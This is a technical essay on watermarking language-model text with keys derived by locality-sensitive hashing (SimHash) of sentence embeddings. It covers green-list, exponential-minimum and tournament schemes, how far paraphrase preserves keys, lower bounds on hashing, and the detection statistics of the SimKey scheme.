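# Locality-sensitive hashing of text embeddings as a source of watermark keys that survive paraphrase, and where its collision guarantee fails

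## Why a text watermark needs a key that survives rewording

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's provider adds to the model's output during generation. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a detector with a secret key can find it without the prompt and usually without running the model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content, as Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains.

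*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes two other ways to recognise machine text. A provider can store everything its model writes and search for matches, but this means keeping its users' conversations. Someone can also train a classifier to recognise machine prose, but such classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar material and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than others. A watermark avoids both problems, but its detector has to recover the key that the generator used at every word, and most schemes compute that key from the exact words just before. If someone rewords the text, the detector can no longer recover the key.

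One proposed remedy is to compute the key from the text's meaning. An encoder model turns the preceding text into a vector, and a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to give nearby vectors the same value, turns that vector into a key. This depends on three conditions, each of which can fail: paraphrases and translations must have nearby vectors, nearby vectors must get the same key, and texts with different meanings must get different keys.

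### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities:

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

The software then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. In Anthropic's example, both "overcast" and "grey" are likely after "The weather today was cold and", and a random number determines which appears. A watermark either changes the probabilities before the draw or controls the random number.

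*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that makes tokens on a "green list" more likely to be chosen. The software hashes the preceding token with a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The result seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list holding a fraction γ of the tokens and a red list holding the rest. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws the next token as usual. In the private version, the hash also takes in a secret key, so outsiders cannot rebuild the lists.

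With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. For example, if "overcast" and "grey" each start at 50% and only "overcast" is green, the formula raises "overcast" to 88%. If a red token starts at 99% and all the others are green, it falls only to 93%. The watermark therefore goes mostly where several tokens are plausible, and a sentence with only one sensible continuation carries little of it.

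To detect the mark, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts green tokens. Someone who writes without the key should hit the green list with a fraction γ of their tokens, so for G green tokens among T the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations. In the opening example of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 28 of 36 tokens are green with γ = 0.25. The expected number is 9 and the standard deviation is about 2.6, so z comes to about 7.3 (the paper prints 7.4). Unmarked text exceeds z = 4 only about 3 times in 100,000. At that threshold, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and passages of about 200 tokens, the detector caught 98.4% of marked passages. Most of the misses were text that left the model little choice, such as memorised passages.

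Exponential-minimum sampling, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, replaces the random draw of each token with a choice determined by a seed. The seed yields a number ξ_i between 0 and 1 for every token i, and the generator picks the token with the largest ξ_i^(1/p_i), in the notation of *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and ξ values of 0.5 and 0.8, their scores are 0.37 and 0.48, so the less likely token is chosen. Over all possible seeds, each token is still chosen with its original probability, because the largest score corresponds to the smallest −ln(ξ_i)/p_i, which is exponentially distributed with rate p_i. Chosen tokens tend to have ξ near 1, so the detector recomputes ξ for each token in the text and adds up log(1 − ξ), which is far more negative for marked text than for unmarked text.

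SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme that Dathathri and colleagues describe, chooses each token by a tournament. The seed gives every token a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1 in each of m rounds. The generator draws 2^m candidates from the model's own distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round advances, with ties broken at random, and the final winner becomes the next token. The experiments mostly use m = 30, but the generator doesn't need to draw the roughly one billion candidates this implies. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same tournament as m rescalings of the probabilities. Each round multiplies a token's probability by 1 + g − μ, where g is its score and μ is the total probability of the tokens that scored 1. The detector averages the scores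 of the text's tokens, and this average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

### Where the key comes from

All three methods need a seed at every step, but none depends on where it comes from. *WaterPool* (Huang and Wan, 2024) therefore splits a watermark into two modules. The key module supplies the key during writing and recovers it during detection. The mark module uses the key to choose each token and later to score it. Any key module works with any mark module. The mark module determines how much evidence each token carries and how far the output departs from the model's distribution. The key module largely determines whether the watermark survives edits.

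The simplest key module uses one key forever. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) does this with Unigram, a version of the green-list scheme that uses a single green list for all text. The detector doesn't have to recover a key from the text, so an edit can affect only the token it touches. Zhao and colleagues prove that Unigram is twice as robust to edits as the original scheme with its one-token hash. However, Unigram favors the same words everywhere, so an observer who collects enough output can start to guess the list from word frequencies. Zhao and colleagues accept this, arguing that an attacker without access to the original model would find the guess hard to exploit, and that the provider can refresh the list now and then. But the detector then has to try every retired list on old text.

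A provider can instead share a long list of random keys with the detector. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) start each response at a random place in the list and use the keys in order, returning to the beginning if they reach the end. The detector does not know the starting place, so it compares the text with every stretch of the list, allowing for inserted and deleted tokens. Because the keys do not depend on the words, rewording cannot change them. With exponential-minimum sampling on two of their three models, they could detect the watermark (p ≤ 0.01) from 35 tokens even after randomly editing 40–50% of them. On the third, Alpaca-7B, whose answers to instructions vary less, only about a quarter of responses were detectable at that level even before editing.

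The cyclic list scales poorly. The detector's work grows in proportion to the list's length n, and two responses are likely to share a starting place after about √n calls, or 100 calls for a list of 10,000 entries. To keep T responses of m tokens each jointly indistinguishable from ordinary output, n has to grow faster than mT². Ignoring constants, this bound implies that a million responses of 200 tokens would need a list of more than 2 × 10¹⁴ entries, which the detector would have to search for each text. A shorter list is faster to search but reuses its entries more often, which lets an attacker learn about them from fewer queries.

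Reusing a key also hurts quality, even in distortion-free schemes, which preserve the model's distribution only on average over keys. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that a provider still has to manage key rotation to keep responses varied. Huang and Wan see a conflict within the key module, because using a fresh key for every response improves the output but enlarges the search for the right key. Their own module draws a fresh key each time and uses a search by meaning to find it again.

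Hashing the last h tokens removes the search, because the detector can hash the same tokens to recover the key. If h is small, short phrases recur with the same key and push the model towards the same continuation each time. Kuditipudi and colleagues found this bias plainly visible in answers to prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies." A small h also helps an attacker tabulate every list by brute force, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate takes |V|^(1+h) tokens for a vocabulary of size |V|. For 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion at h = 1 and about 3 × 10²³ at h = 4. A large h avoids both problems but makes the watermark fragile, since one changed token scrambles the keys of the h tokens after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend 2 or 3 for the plain hash. SynthID-Text uses 4 in its published experiments and switches the watermark off whenever a window of tokens has already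 served as a key in the same response.

### What paraphrase does to a hashed key

If a paraphrase keeps each token independently with probability s, a key hashed from h tokens survives with probability about s^h, because all h tokens must survive. For h = 4, a light edit with s = 0.9 leaves 66% of the keys intact, so it does limited harm to the watermark. A thorough rewrite with s = 0.5 leaves only 6%, which nearly destroys it.

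The marked token must also survive, so the share of tokens still carrying evidence falls to s^(h+1). The table below gives calculated, not measured, values for a green-list watermark at s = 0.5. It starts from the average of 159.5 green tokens in 200 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, which gives z = 8.4 before any editing. It assumes that the initial strength is the same for every h, and that a token is green half the time if it has lost its key or replaced a marked token.

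| Tokens hashed (h) | Keys that survive | Tokens still carrying the mark | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed list) | 100% | 50% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6% | 3% | 0.3 |

A better key could raise the bottom row from 0.3 to at most 4.2, the value in the top row. Even if the key were computed from meaning and survived every paraphrase, half the marked words would still be gone. This is one reason to mark whole sentences instead of words.

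The independence assumption is pessimistic because real paraphrasers leave names and stock phrases unchanged, so intact windows are more common than s^h suggests. Longer text also helps, since z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, but at h = 4 the paraphrased text in the table would need about 46,000 tokens to reach z = 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also offer a hash that is less sensitive to edits. It derives the key from the candidate token and just one of the h tokens before it, chosen pseudorandomly, so changing one earlier token affects a given position with probability only 1/h. However, the key still depends on particular words, which a rewrite replaces.

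Letting a rewrite remove the watermark seems reasonable when a person rewrites by hand, but the case for it is much weaker when an automatic paraphraser keeps the content and takes its user almost no effort. Anthropic suggests that a text in which every word has changed is arguably no longer AI-generated, and Kuditipudi and colleagues ask only that removing a watermark take about as much effort as doing without the model. According to Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, rewording that preserves meaning can change enough token choices to evade even a fixed list.

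A fair measure of such losses holds the false-alarm rate constant, because any detector can catch more marked text by flagging more text overall. The usual method is to score a large sample of unmarked text, set the threshold so that 1% of it scores above, and report the share of marked texts that clear the same threshold. That share is the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), and the FPR should always be stated with it. *SEMFIELD* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) reports an average TPR of 88–90% at 1% FPR for its sentence-level watermarks, over clean and paraphrased text. For one of the two variants, the TPR is above 96% at 5% FPR. Even a 1% FPR is lenient for some uses, since a university that screened 10,000 honest essays would accuse about 100 students.

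The text watermarks now in use rely on fragile keys. Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, and Anthropic confirms that Claude uses a version of the same method, keyed by a secret key and "a few words that come before". Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company's current models carry the mark, but that it may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation. An October update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) extends its marking to text in the EU but doesn't name a method.

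### Measuring closeness of meaning

A key that survives rewording has to come from something that rewording leaves roughly unchanged. The sentence "The council delayed the vote until Friday" and its paraphrase "Councillors put off voting to the end of the week" share almost no words, so hashing their tokens gives unrelated values. An encoder model instead assigns each text a vector, called its embedding, and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. *SIMKEY* (Kodama, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) derives watermark keys using an encoder that produces 384 numbers per text.

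The angle θ between two embeddings v and v′ measures how far apart they are. Its cosine, the cosine similarity, is the inner product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos θ = ⟨v, v′⟩ / (‖v‖ ‖v′‖)

An encoder that outputs only two numbers per text might map the council sentence to (0.8, 0.6) and its paraphrase to (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the angle between them is about 16°. An unrelated sentence, "Octopuses taste with their suckers", might map to (−0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the council sentence and is at 90° to it. These vectors are invented, and real encoders give less tidy results.

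SimHash, the locality-sensitive hash in Kodama and colleagues' scheme, records which side of each of several randomly drawn planes the embedding vector lies on. Rotating the vector by a few degrees often leaves this record unchanged. An ordinary hash of the embedding would be useless as a key because changing the last decimal place of one number would produce an unrelated value.

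## What locality-sensitive hashing guarantees

Locality-sensitive hashing began as a way to search a large collection for the item most like a query. When hundreds of numbers describe each item, the exact methods of the 1990s were hardly faster than comparing the query with every item. In *Approximate Nearest Neighbors* (1998), Indyk and Motwani looked instead for an item almost as close as the closest one. Two inputs collide when a hash function gives them the same value, and Indyk and Motwani proposed hash functions for which nearby objects collide much more often than distant ones. A program then only has to examine the items that collide with the query.

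Suppose a program draws a function h at random from a family of hash functions. The family is (r, cr, p₁, p₂)-sensitive, with c > 1 and p₁ > p₂, if every pair of inputs x and y satisfies

Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≥ p₁ when dist(x, y) ≤ r

Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ p₂ when dist(x, y) ≥ cr

Pairs within r are near, and pairs at cr or beyond are far. The definition sets no particular bound for pairs in between. Indyk and Motwani's search problem has the same gap. If the closest stored item lies between the two distances, either answer is correct. They considered this acceptable because any numerical distance is only a rough stand-in for similarity. The gap matters more for a watermark key, since a text and a version with one altered fact could easily fall into it.

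The simplest example works on strings of d bits, where the distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ (the Hamming distance). The hash picks one position at random and returns the bit there. Two strings that differ in 10 of 100 positions collide with probability 0.9, and two that differ in 50 collide with probability 0.5.

### How SimHash turns an angle into a probability

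The relevant distance between embeddings is the angle between them. Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (2002) takes a hash for angles from an algorithm in Goemans and Williamson's *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995). Goemans and Williamson designed the algorithm to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. It assigns each node a vector, then separates the vectors with a random plane through the origin. Charikar noticed that the side of the plane on which a vector falls is a locality-sensitive hash of that vector.

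To compute one bit, SimHash draws a vector g whose coordinates are independent Gaussian random numbers. The bit for an embedding v is 1 if the inner product ⟨g, v⟩ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The vectors perpendicular to g form a hyperplane, so the bit records which side of it v lies on.

Take two embeddings u and v at an angle θ. They span a flat, two-dimensional plane. Only the part of g within this plane affects the two inner products, because the rest of g is perpendicular to both u and v. A Gaussian vector favours no direction, so this part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. The hyperplane therefore crosses the plane in a line through the origin whose direction is uniformly random. The two bits differ exactly when this line passes between u and v. A line returns to its starting position after half a turn, or π radians, and during that half turn it lies between u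 and v for an angle of θ. The bits therefore differ with probability θ/π, which gives

Pr[h(u) = h(v)] = 1 − θ/π

The number of dimensions has dropped out, so the formula is the same for embeddings of two numbers and of 384.

The invented vectors for the council sentence (0.8, 0.6), its paraphrase (0.6, 0.8) and the octopus sentence (−0.6, 0.8) show how coarse a single bit is. If g = (1, 1), the inner products are 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2, so all three sentences get a 1. If g = (1, −1), they are 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, so the paraphrase gets the same bit as the octopus sentence and a different bit from the council sentence. Across all possible g, the council sentence gets the same bit as its paraphrase 91% of the time and the same bit as the octopus sentence 50% of the time.

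Charikar's definition of locality-sensitive hashing is stricter than Indyk and Motwani's because it requires the collision probability to equal a similarity measure at every distance. SimHash meets this definition, so its collision probability is known even for pairs that are neither near nor far. That probability falls linearly with the angle between two embeddings, from 1 at 0° to 0.5 at 90° and 0 at 180°. A sudden drop at the angle where the meaning changes would suit a watermark better than this steady decline.

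### What happens with several bits

A single bit allows only two keys, so watermarks combine several. With b independently drawn hyperplanes, a vector gets a signature of b bits, and two vectors have the same signature only if all b bits agree. The probabilities multiply:

Pr[same signature] = (1 − θ/π)^b

Kodama and colleagues give this formula as the guarantee for their watermark key and use b = 4 in their experiments. The table shows values calculated from the formula.

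| Angle θ | Cosine similarity | 1 bit | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.000015 |

Even at a cosine similarity of 0.94, a four-bit key changes 38% of the time. For the key to stay the same 90% of the time, the embedding can move by at most about 4.7° with four bits and 1.2° with sixteen. The formula does not predict how far a paraphrase moves an embedding, so that distance has to be measured.

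The formula has the same form as s^h, the survival rate of a key hashed from h tokens. At an angle of 20°, a four-bit semantic key is as likely to survive as a key hashed from four tokens that each survive with probability 0.89. Hashing the meaning helps only to the extent that rewording changes the angle less than it changes the words.

More bits make it less likely that unrelated texts share a key, but they also separate texts that ought to share one. A single number, ρ, describes the exchange rate:

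ρ = ln(1/p₁) / ln(1/p₂), or equivalently p₁ = p₂^ρ

The near collision rate is thus the far collision rate raised to the power ρ. Adding bits multiplies the logarithms of both rates by the same factor, so ρ stays the same. For SimHash, with near pairs at 20° and far pairs at 90°, ρ is 0.118/0.693 ≈ 0.17. Limiting far collisions to one in a thousand pairs takes about 10 bits, and 31% of near pairs still collide. Limiting them to one in a million takes about 20 bits, and fewer than 10% of near pairs still collide. If unrelated texts lie at 60° instead of 90°, ρ rises to 0.29, and only 13% of near pairs collide at the one-in-a-thousand limit.

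This loss comes from requiring an exact match. Charikar also used SimHash to estimate the angle between two vectors, by multiplying the share of bits that differ by 180°. For two vectors at 20°, 256 bits give an estimate with a standard error of about 3.5°, easily enough to tell them from an unrelated pair, but the probability that all 256 bits agree is about 10⁻¹³. Adding bits therefore improves the angle estimate but makes the signature nearly useless as a key.

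### How much a better hash could gain

No hash can make keys survive every small change and still differ reliably after a large one. Charikar's paper gives a short argument for this. If x and z have different hash values, any y must differ from at least one of them, so the probability of a mismatch between x and z is at most the sum of the mismatch probabilities for x and y and for y and z. If a series of texts leads from one topic to an unrelated one in nine steps of 10°, and the texts at the two ends are to share a key only once in 16 cases, at least one step must change the key with probability 10% or more. With a four-bit SimHash, every such step changes the key with probability 20%.

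The same argument rules out a hash whose collision probability equals the cosine similarity itself. For three vectors at 0°, 45° and 90° in one plane, the mismatch probability would have to be 0.29 for each pair 45° apart and 1 for the pair 90° apart, but the last probability can't exceed the sum of the other two.

*Lower bounds on Locality Sensitive Hashing* (Motwani, Naor and Panigrahy, 2007) gave the first lower bound on ρ, and *Optimal lower bounds for locality sensitive hashing (except when q is tiny)* (O'Donnell, Wu and Zhou, 2009) raised it to the best possible value. In high dimensions, ρ must be at least about 1/c for bit strings and 1/c² for straight-line distance, including distance between points on a sphere. The proof for bit strings uses the rate at which a random string collides with a copy in which some bits have flipped. Identical strings always collide, so this rate is 1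 when the amount of noise, t, is zero. The logarithm of the rate is a convex function of t, so it falls most steeply at the start, and the rate cannot stay at 1 for near pairs and then drop sharply. If pairs with noise ct collide at a rate q, pairs with noise t collide at a rate of at most q^(1/c).

O'Donnell and colleagues also explain the qualification in their title with a deliberately useless hash family. For every near pair, the family contains one function that makes only that pair collide. Far pairs never collide, so ρ is 0, but a randomly drawn function almost never makes a given near pair collide. A low ρ is therefore not enough for a watermark, which needs a high p₁.

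Better hashes than SimHash do exist. Andoni, Indyk and colleagues (2015), in *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance*, analysed the cross-polytope hash, which rotates a vector at random and returns the coordinate axis, with its sign, that lies closest to the result. An embedding of 384 numbers can thus take 768 values. Written in terms of angles, their theorem states that ln(1/p) is approximately tan²(θ/2) · ln d in d dimensions. The logarithm of d cancels in the ratio, and for 20° against 90° ρ approaches 0.031. At that value, a far rate of one in a thousand would leave 81% of near pairs intact, against 31% for SimHash. (The figure of 0.031 lies below 1/c² for these angles, which is no contradiction, because the general bound applies to the hardest choice of r.)

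However, ρ approaches this limit extremely slowly as the number of regions grows. In one of the paper's examples, near pairs lie at about 41° and far pairs at 90°. SimHash has a ρ of 0.38 for these angles, and the limit is 1/7, or 0.14. Any hash would need more than 100,000 regions to bring ρ down to 0.2. The paper also proves a bound on p₁ for a given rate of collisions between random vectors, which is more relevant to watermark keys because they use few regions. For one bit, SimHash already meets this bound. With 16 regions, a numerical evaluation gives a ceiling of about 0.73 for pairs at 20°, while four-bit SimHash reaches 0.62. For the equivalent of 16 bits, the ceiling is about 0.44, while SimHash reaches 0.15. A better hash could therefore improve on SimHash somewhat, especially with long signatures, but even an ideal hash with 16 equally likely values would change the key for more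 than a quarter of pairs at 20°.

These limits assume that the designer chooses the hash family without looking at the data. A search index can do better by fitting its hash functions to the stored collection. *Tight Lower Bounds for Data-Dependent Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2015) proves that the best exponent for straight-line distance is then 1/(2c² − 1), or 1/7 instead of 1/4 when c = 2. A watermark has no fixed collection to fit, because its hash must handle text that nobody has written yet.

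Another approach replaces the hash with many overlapping caps on the sphere and lists which caps contain a vector. *A Tour of Locality Sensitive Filtering on the Sphere* (Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues, 2026) shows that random caps reach the optimal exponent ρ = 1/c² in high dimensions. Caps chosen without looking at the data can't do better, because any such scheme can be converted into a locality-sensitive hash with essentially the same ρ, as an earlier result showed.

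### How a search index recovers lost pairs

Search engines live comfortably with a hash that loses most near pairs, because they can try again. An index stores the whole collection in L separate tables, each with its own independently drawn hyperplanes, and examines every item that shares the query's signature in at least one table. If a near pair collides in one table with probability p₁^b, it collides somewhere with probability

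1 − (1 − p₁^b)^L

AND amplification requires all b bits to agree, and OR amplification requires a match in at least one of L tables. Together they can make near pairs almost certain to collide while keeping collisions between far pairs rare. *ZK-Value* (2026), a system for verifiable data valuation, uses this arrangement of SimHash bits and tables.

An index might hold a million texts, one at 20° from the query and the rest at 90°. With 20 bits per table, the near text matches in a given table only 9.5% of the time, but with 32 tables the index finds it 96% of the time. About one unrelated text per table also matches by chance, which leaves some 30 false candidates. The program eliminates these by computing their true angles, so it makes about 30 comparisons instead of a million. For a collection of n items, the standard recipe needs on the order of n^ρ tables, which is why theorists care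 so much about ρ.

An index can also save memory by searching neighbouring buckets, a technique called multiprobe. A near item that misses the query's bucket usually lands in one with a slightly different signature. In experiments by Andoni, Indyk and colleagues, the best settings for SimHash used 19 to 30 bits per table, and searching neighbouring buckets recovered many of the near items outside the query's bucket.

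Watermark detection has none of this help by default. The generator chooses each token with one key, normally computed by passing the signature through a cryptographic hash. If one bit of the signature changes, the detector computes an unrelated key, from which it cannot detect that the signatures nearly matched. The detector also has no stored original to check a candidate against, because watermarks are meant to work without an archive of users' text.

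The scheme of Kodama and colleagues uses four SimHash instances, each with its own hyperplanes. The generator picks one at random for each token, and the detector tries all four and keeps the best score. The original key survives only if the embedding keeps its signature in the instance the generator used, because a match in any other instance yields a key that had no influence on the token. The extra instances therefore don't raise the chance of survival as extra hash tables would, and for two embeddings 20° apart that chance is still 62%.

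Trying more keys also makes chance matches more likely. Under exponential-minimum sampling, a token written without the key has a 10% chance of a pseudorandom number above 0.9 under one key, and a 34% chance under the best of four. Kodama and colleagues correct their p-values for this, which keeps false alarms under control but makes each real match weaker evidence. A detector could also try neighbouring signatures, as multiprobe does, but would need the same kind of correction.

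A watermark can also count the agreeing bits in two signatures instead of requiring an exact match. This count follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1 − θ/π. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the signatures of neighbouring sentences and accepts a new sentence if enough bits agree, for example six out of eight. Accepting six or more matching bits instead of requiring all eight raises the match rate from 39% to 95% at 20°, and from 0.4% to 14% at 90°. The lower bounds on ρ do not limit this kind of test, because they concern hashes whose values must be equal. However, a detector that needs a secret seed for the next word cannot use the test, because it has only one signature and the test compares two.

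### What the probability refers to

The 62% for a four-bit key at 20° is an average over possible hyperplanes. Two fixed embeddings at that angle will have matching signatures in 62% of random draws of four hyperplanes. A working watermark uses only one such draw. In Kodama and colleagues' scheme, the hyperplanes depend on the provider's long-lived secret (the salt), the instance number and the bit number, and they stay the same for every position in every text. Once the provider has chosen the salt, a given passage and its paraphrase either share a signature or do not, and rerunning the detector cannot change the result.

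A short secret can replace fresh random numbers in choosing the hyperplanes. Charikar notes that for n vectors, a pseudorandom generator can expand on the order of (log n)² random bits into suitable hyperplanes.

Once the hyperplanes are fixed, the formula gives a provider no guarantee for a particular salt on a particular subject. If embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, the average over many pairs of texts would be close to the average over many salts. But real texts on one subject tend to cluster. A hyperplane that cuts through a cluster will separate many pairs there, while another salt might produce no hyperplane that cuts through it.

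Errors within one document are also correlated. When the key for each word depends on the text before it, neighbouring contexts share most of their words and have similar embeddings, so a paraphrase that pushes one across a hyperplane will often push the next across too. In a passage of 200 tokens with a 62% survival rate, about 125 keys survive on average. The standard deviation would be about 7 keys if every key failed independently, but about 31 if keys survived or failed in blocks of 20. In the extreme case, where all the contexts share one embedding before the paraphrase and another after it, 62% of documents would keep every key and the rest would lose them all.

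The four instances in Kodama and colleagues' scheme help with this problem, though they do not raise the average. The scheme divides a document's tokens among four independently drawn sets of hyperplanes, so every key is lost only if all four sets fail. In the extreme case, that happens to about 2% of documents, instead of 38% with a single set. A detector that treats errors as independent would still overestimate how evenly its evidence survives, and tests on many sentences from a few documents would have the same weakness.

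### Inputs chosen after seeing the answers

The guarantee also assumes that the two inputs are oblivious, meaning they were chosen without knowledge of the hash. But an adaptive user sees earlier answers before choosing the next input, and those answers may reveal something about the system's random choices.

*On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) proves how much this can matter for a search index that stores bit strings and hashes them by reading randomly chosen positions. The adversary knows the stored strings and the parameters but not which positions the hash functions read, and can only submit queries and see what the index returns. The result requires one stored string to be isolated, meaning at least 2cr away from every other stored string.

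Under these conditions and some limits on the parameters, the adversary can find a query within distance r of the isolated string for which the index returns nothing when it should return that string. If δ is the index's failure probability for a fixed query, the number of queries needed grows as log(cr) · log(1/δ), while random guessing would need on the order of 1/δ. For δ of one in a million and cr = 60, the adversary needs roughly a hundred queries, compared with a million for random guessing, ignoring constants that may be large. The original guarantee still holds, because the index answers almost every query correctly if the user fixes the query in advance.

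The method was less effective in experiments without a properly isolated string. Kapralov and colleagues tested it on data sets that included handwritten digits, records of web visits and descriptions of mushrooms. On most data sets, it reliably made the index miss an answer only at distances much larger than r, where there is no firm guarantee.

The theorem does not carry over directly to SimHash with secret hyperplanes. Changing one bit of a string affects only the hash functions that read that position, so an answer from the index can expose a specific part of the secret, whereas in SimHash every coordinate contributes to every bit. Someone who edits a text also can't move its embedding to an arbitrary point, because the encoder determines the embedding of each wording. A watermark detector usually returns one score that combines the evidence from hundreds of keys across a whole passage,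 while an index reports whether it found a particular item. If the provider keeps the detector private, an outsider can learn only from the marked text.

None of this proves that SimHash keys withstand adaptive use. Kodama and colleagues' scheme, with four bits and four instances, uses the same 16 hyperplanes for every text it marks, so anything an outsider learns about them remains useful until the provider changes the salt.

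*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) compares and extends several defences for search indexes. An index can choose uniformly at random among all acceptable answers, which reveals little about its hash functions. It can also keep about √Q copies of itself for Q queries and combine their answers with calibrated noise. In low dimensions, it can use enough hash functions to answer every possible query correctly with high probability, though the memory this takes grows with the number of dimensions. This last method does not work for a watermark key, because extra hash functions help an index only because it can accept a match in any table. Adding noise is a closer fit, since a detector returns a score, which can be blurred slightly and still be useful.

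## Turning a hashed context into a watermark key

SimHash reduces an embedding to a short string of bits. To use it for watermarking, a generator must turn those bits into a seed before every token, and a detector must recover the same seeds from text that someone may have edited. SimKey, the key module of Kodama and colleagues, does this in the most direct way.

### Generation

For each new token, the generator carries out five steps:

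1. It embeds the preceding text with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a public sentence encoder, and obtains a vector v.
2. It draws an index at random from 1 to k. Each index stands for a separate SimHash instance with its own hyperplanes.
3. For each j from 1 to b, it hashes the index, j and the salt, uses the result to seed a Gaussian vector r_j, and records the sign of ⟨v, r_j⟩ as one bit.
4. It hashes the b bits together with the index and the salt. The output is the key.
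5. It passes the key to the mark module, which chooses the token.

The random index is meant to limit repetition. A text that stays on one subject can keep the same signature for many tokens, so with a single instance the mark module would favour the same words each time. With k = 4, it switches at random among four sets of favoured words.

### Detection

The detector has the salt and the text but not the indices, which the generator never stored. At each position, it embeds the preceding text again and computes the key for every index. For each key, it computes a cost, a number that tends to be low if the generator used that key to choose the token. It keeps the lowest of the k costs at each position, adds these minima over the text, and converts the total into a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would have a total at least as low.

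For exponential-minimum sampling, the cost is −ln ξ, where ξ is the token's pseudorandom number under that key. In unmarked text ξ is uniform, so the cost follows an exponential distribution with rate 1. The lowest of k independent costs is exponential with rate k, and the sum S of n such minima follows a gamma distribution with shape n and rate k. The p-value for an observed total s therefore has a closed form:

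p = Pr[S ≤ s] = 1 − e^(−ks) Σ_{m=0}^{n−1} (ks)^m / m!

With 100 tokens and k = 4, the total for unmarked text averages 25. A total of 17 gives p ≈ 0.00017, or about one false alarm in 6,000 unmarked texts. For mark modules with discrete scores, the detector computes the distribution of a single minimum and numerically convolves n copies of it.

The formula treats the positions as independent. Kodama and colleagues call this an accurate approximation, since each seed is a pseudorandom function of the context. The approximation suits a token hash better than SimKey, whose signatures recur by design. A word that reappears under the same signatures has the same cost as before, so it adds no new evidence. In the extreme case where every cost occurs twice, 100 tokens contain only 50 independent costs, and unmarked text reaches a total of 17 with probability 0.006, about 36 times what the formula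 predicts. A provider can avoid this error by setting the threshold from the scores of real unmarked texts.

### The price of four indices

Only the signature the generator used helps recover the key, so the four indices do not work as OR amplification. When an embedding moves by 20°, at least one of the four signatures survives 98% of the time, but the one the generator used still survives 62% of the time. Kodama and colleagues come close to describing the indices as OR amplification when they write that the right key remains recoverable for some index.

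The other three keys also make the signal harder to see, even in unedited text. Under the right key, the cost of a token that had probability p averages p, against 1 for an unmarked token. Taking the lowest of k costs changes these averages to p/(1 + (k − 1)p) and 1/k. In units of the standard deviation of an unmarked token's score, the signal per token falls from

1 − p to (1 − p) / (1 + (k − 1)p)

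For a token with probability p = 0.3 and k = 4, the signal per token falls from 0.70 to 0.37. Because confidence grows with the square root of the text's length, a detector then needs about 3.6 times as much text. The factor is only 1.7 at p = 0.1, but more than 6 at p = 0.5. These figures are calculated from the exponential distributions above, not measured.

Green lists are affected much more. Kodama and colleagues warn that with several indices, many unmarked tokens will be green under at least one, and they suggest turning off the random index for such schemes. With γ = 0.5 and four lists, 94% of unmarked tokens are green on at least one. In the marked text of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, where about 80% of tokens were green under the right key, the share would be only slightly higher, at 97%. Over 200 tokens of unedited text, that would reduce z from 8.4 to about 2.2.

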